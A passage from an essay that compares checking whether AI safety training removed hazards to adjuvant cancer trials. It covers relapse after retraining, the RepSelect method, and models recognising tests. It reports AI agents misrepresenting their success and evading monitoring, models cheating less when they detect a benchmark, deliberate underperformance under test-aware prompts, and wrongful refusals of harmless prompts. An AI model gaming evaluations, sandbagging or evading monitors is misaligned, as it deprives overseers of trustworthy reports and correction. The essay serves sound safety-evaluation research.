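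Suppose the training against persuasion were an add-on. It worked perfectly by the persuasion test, reducing disclosure from 45 per cent to zero. But it made things worse by the test that used a weaker model's answers, although some of that difference may be chance because there were only 51 hard problems.

Retraining also damages the skill it is supposed to reveal. The original model was not hiding the skill, yet retraining cut its score from 71 per cent to between 24 and 32 per cent. A treated model that scores 29 per cent after retraining has therefore relapsed almost completely. Researchers who compared that score with the original's 71 per cent before retraining would think the treated model had mostly resisted relapse.

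Barez and colleagues warn that focusing too much on a few measures can lead evaluators to neglect other ways unlearning fails. The group running a trial should use several relapse tests and run each one on untreated exposed models too. A benefit on any one test can reveal residue, as long as the add-on does not slow fresh learning and the analysis allows for the number of tests. A conclusion that the hazard has been removed is much less secure, because it covers only the tests that the group ran.

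### No add-on has the record of a proven drug

When the first adjuvant trials began, doctors had already seen chemotherapy shrink visible tumours. If the same drugs then reduced relapse, the natural explanation was that they had killed cancer cells too few to see. Safety researchers have no measure with a comparable record, because nobody has shown that any treatment removes what remains of a hazard and does nothing else. Distillation into a fresh network has the best evidence so far, but it takes a lot of compute.

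Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tried to make a treatment that needs less computation and is selective about what it changes. They ranked the patterns of internal activity that hazardous text produces in a model from most to least prominent. The most prominent patterns carried general content that the model also needs for harmless text, including the words "virus" and "the". Details specific to the hazard were in the less prominent patterns.

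Within the patterns they analysed, ordinary unlearning methods made 33 to 41 per cent of their changes in the 50 most prominent ones. So did an attacker's retraining, at 34 per cent, which may be why retraining undoes those methods so easily. RepSelect made only about 6 per cent of its changes there, because it damps the prominent patterns before working out how to change the weights:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i)·⟨a, v_i⟩·v_i

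Here a is the model's internal activity, v_i is one of the 512 most prominent patterns, λ_i is that pattern's prominence, and λ_min is the lowest prominence among the 512. A pattern with ten times the lowest prominence keeps a tenth of its influence.

After this treatment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned the correct answers to hazardous biology questions a probability of 0.017. Ten rounds of retraining raised this to 0.033 at most. Across 15 combinations of model and subject, RepSelect's benefit after retraining was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival method. This makes it a promising candidate for an add-on. But the models had already learned the material, so the results don't show whether RepSelect would also slow learning in a model that had not been trained on it.

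Being given second can also make an add-on less effective. Before removing a hazard, RepSelect briefly trains the model to display it, using a temporary set of extra weights. Leaving out this step made little difference for biology and hacking, which the models displayed freely, but it removed 14 to 66 per cent of the benefit for flattery, abusive answers and facts about real people. If a primary measure stops the model from displaying a hazard in tests without fully removing it, the add-on may therefore miss it too, and the trial would then find no benefit although residue remained.

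Other researchers have already combined two measures. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that knowledge could still return after an unlearning technique called CIR, and that adding a second technique, MCU, substantially lowered accuracy after retraining. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 examples raised the score of a model treated by negative preference optimisation to 63 per cent on hazardous biology questions. When a measure called BECON was added, the score after retraining was 36 per cent. BECON is designed to make a model resist relearning, and such a measure would probably make a clean model resist learning as well. So although both results look like evidence of residue, the BECON result might have occurred without any.

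Even when an add-on acts on residue, it may only suppress the residue more deeply. In the experiment by Finke and colleagues, training the model to resist retraining cut disclosure in the ordinary-chat test from 23 to 3 per cent, but the model kept its earlier knowledge. With 512 steps of retraining instead of 64, it disclosed 40 per cent. Someone who read this as an add-on trial would be right that residue had remained after the earlier training, but wrong to conclude that the add-on had removed it.

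The main inference still holds despite this objection, as it did with drugs that only delayed relapse, because an add-on cannot suppress residue that isn't there. But the trial cannot show that the add-on arm is clean unless the group also compares that arm with never-exposed models.

Choosing an add-on by its relapse rate makes deeper suppression harder to notice. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about catching misaligned models through repeated testing and retraining, warns that each round of fixing and retesting favours models that can get past the tests. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method over 30 attempts to do well after retraining, so their results partly reflect how well each method could adapt to that test. A group could sensibly keep one relapse test out of all tuning, though this is not foolproof. Finke and colleagues did this with the pirate English, and their final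 model still disclosed only 3 per cent.

### Averages can hide the worst case

Adjuvant trials ask whether a treatment helps on average, because a doctor can rarely do better than the average for similar patients. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker's prompts work 1 per cent of the time and an add-on halves that rate. The chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is then

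without the add-on: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent

with the add-on: 1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92 per cent

The add-on has halved the average and made very little difference to a patient attacker.

The experiment on withheld vulnerabilities has the same pattern across tests. Training against persuasion reduced average disclosure across all seven tests from 20 to 14 per cent, but the worst result fell only from 45 to 43 per cent.

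Rare misbehaviour can cause the same problem without an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2 per cent. If a trial gave each model 50 tasks, a model with a 2 per cent chance of misbehaving on each task would have more than a one-in-three chance of a perfect record. A catastrophic act that happens once in a million sessions would almost certainly not appear in either arm, but could happen regularly in a product with many millions of users.

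A randomised trial does not have to compare averages, though. Sondej and colleagues scored each model by its worst result during ten rounds of retraining, since a real attacker would stop at the most successful point. A trial could similarly compare the arms on each model's worst result across several tests. It would still cover only the attacks somebody had thought of, and rare events would need far more testing than common ones.

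The worst case is less of a problem for someone trying to *refute* a claim of removal, because they need only one attack that reliably works better on treated models than on never-exposed ones, whatever the averages are. A trial based on averages is therefore still useful for finding residue, but it offers little reassurance about misuse or rare disasters.

### Researchers can take a model apart

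Oncologists had to infer indirectly whether stray cells remained because they could not search a living patient's whole body for them. AI researchers can copy a model, retrain one copy until it breaks and tamper with the internal activity of another. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of unlearned models without changing their weights. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. Since the weights had not changed, they must still have contained the knowledge.

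An add-on trial would need dozens of models to reach the same conclusion less directly. This difference from cancer weakens the case for such a trial more than any other difference does, because it removes much of the need for one.

A defender of the trial could answer that inspecting a model's internals settles the question only if it finds something. Chemotherapy acted on cells that no scan could show, and an add-on might similarly act on residue of the hazard that no known inspection can find. This is possible, but researchers would first have to show, on models without the hazard, that the add-on does not affect new learning.

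Researchers also have to start their inspection again with each kind of model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests and then traced how the refusals arose in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. After ordinary fine-tuning, one attention head dominated in the Llama model, whereas the components they examined in Gemma all contributed to a similar degree. A researcher who knew where to look in one model would not necessarily be able to use that knowledge to inspect the other.

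An AI developer can keep an untreated copy of a model as a control. The copy harms nobody as long as it stays secure, so the developer does not face the ethical dilemma that left the British osteosarcoma trial without an untreated group.

### Models may recognise the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which a tumour cannot do. Many models can now recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

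Some of this skill comes from recognising the format of well-known benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that when format was controlled for, the best open model scored only 0.62 and some did no better than guessing. Models also rarely mention what they have noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six open models they studied, but no model showed any sign of this awareness in more than about 6 per cent of its answers.

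It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic weakened some of the internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more.

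In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

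Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested didn't significantly change their scores, but telling them the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose moved scores in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

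Outsiders have little evidence of how awareness of being tested affects the newest models. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

Models can also hold back an ability on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 wrong answers that models gave under prompts designed to make them underperform. In 99.3 per cent of cases, the model had reasoned explicitly about being tested, and replacing that reasoning with its reasoning from an ordinary run restored the correct answer. The restored answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the substituted reasoning had already led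 to the correct answer in the ordinary run.

Both arms of an add-on trial take the same test, so if recognition hides the same share of relapses in each arm, it makes a real benefit look smaller but does not create a false one. An add-on that changes how models respond to tests is more dangerous because it can create a false benefit. Suppose 40 per cent of models would relapse in ordinary use, and half of those look safe during the test, so that the trial records 20 per cent. An add-on that halved relapse would reduce the recorded rate to 10 per cent. An add-on that left relapse unchanged would produce the same rate if it made three-quarters of the relapsing models look safe instead of half. Add-ons that train a model on scenarios resembling the test seem most likely to have this effect.

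One remedy is to make the test as close to real use as possible. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes rerunning real conversations, with identifying details removed, on the new model. This would suit a developer's own trial better than an independent one because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot get such private data.

A trial could also include models that researchers have trained to withhold what they can do, such as those of Finke and colleagues, as an especially demanding positive control. If the relapse test cannot bring out what these models withhold, a good result from the treated models is much weaker evidence that the hazard is gone.

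Test recognition is probably a minor problem for invented facts in very small models, where the trial keeps most of its value, but it is a serious one for the behaviour of leading commercial models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one such model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested. A randomised comparison between two arms of that model would have had the same problem.

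### One model is like one patient

Cancer trials enrol many different people, so their results can guide the treatment of the next patient. A leading commercial model is one of a kind, and applying a safety measure to a hundred copies of it is like treating the same patient a hundred times.

The next model may respond quite differently to the same training. Nguyen and colleagues trained their three models on examples that explained why a request was safe or harmful. In Llama, this raised wrongful refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 6 to 43 per cent. In Gemma, the rate went from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

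Testing copies of a single model can be an advantage for a developer, because it lets researchers estimate the safety measure's effect on the model it plans to release. Doctors cannot see how the same patient would have done without the drugs. The developer would, however, have to repeat the trial for each new model.

### Some behaviours may leave nothing to remove

The cancer comparison assumes that a safety measure can leave something behind in the model, as treatment can leave tumour cells. This is a reasonable assumption for knowledge of a pathogen, and some behaviours also have a distinct mechanism, like the circuit that makes models follow cues. Other behaviours may be just a shifted tendency, such as being somewhat too ready to flatter or threaten. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing specific knowledge cannot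 reliably correct them.

For such behaviours, high blood pressure is a better comparison than cancer. Everybody has some blood pressure, and a drug can lower it even in healthy people. If a second drug lowers it further, that does not prove the first drug failed to bring it back to normal. Similarly, an ordinary model has some tendency to give harmful answers even without any special bad training, and an add-on may reduce that tendency in any model.

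The results for RepSelect suggest that tendencies are also harder to treat. On answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the treatment lowered the probability of each token by about 13 per cent after retraining. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a long answer, so a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001). But that reduction applies to one exact wording, and the model could easily write a different cruel answer.

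If the hazard is only a tendency, it makes little sense to ask what share of treated models contain residue. Researchers can still test whether treated models misbehave more often than never-exposed ones, before and after the same retraining. They cannot make that comparison for blackmail, because there is no never-exposed model. In that case, an add-on trial could estimate how much a second measure helps, but it could not show whether the first had removed the hazard.
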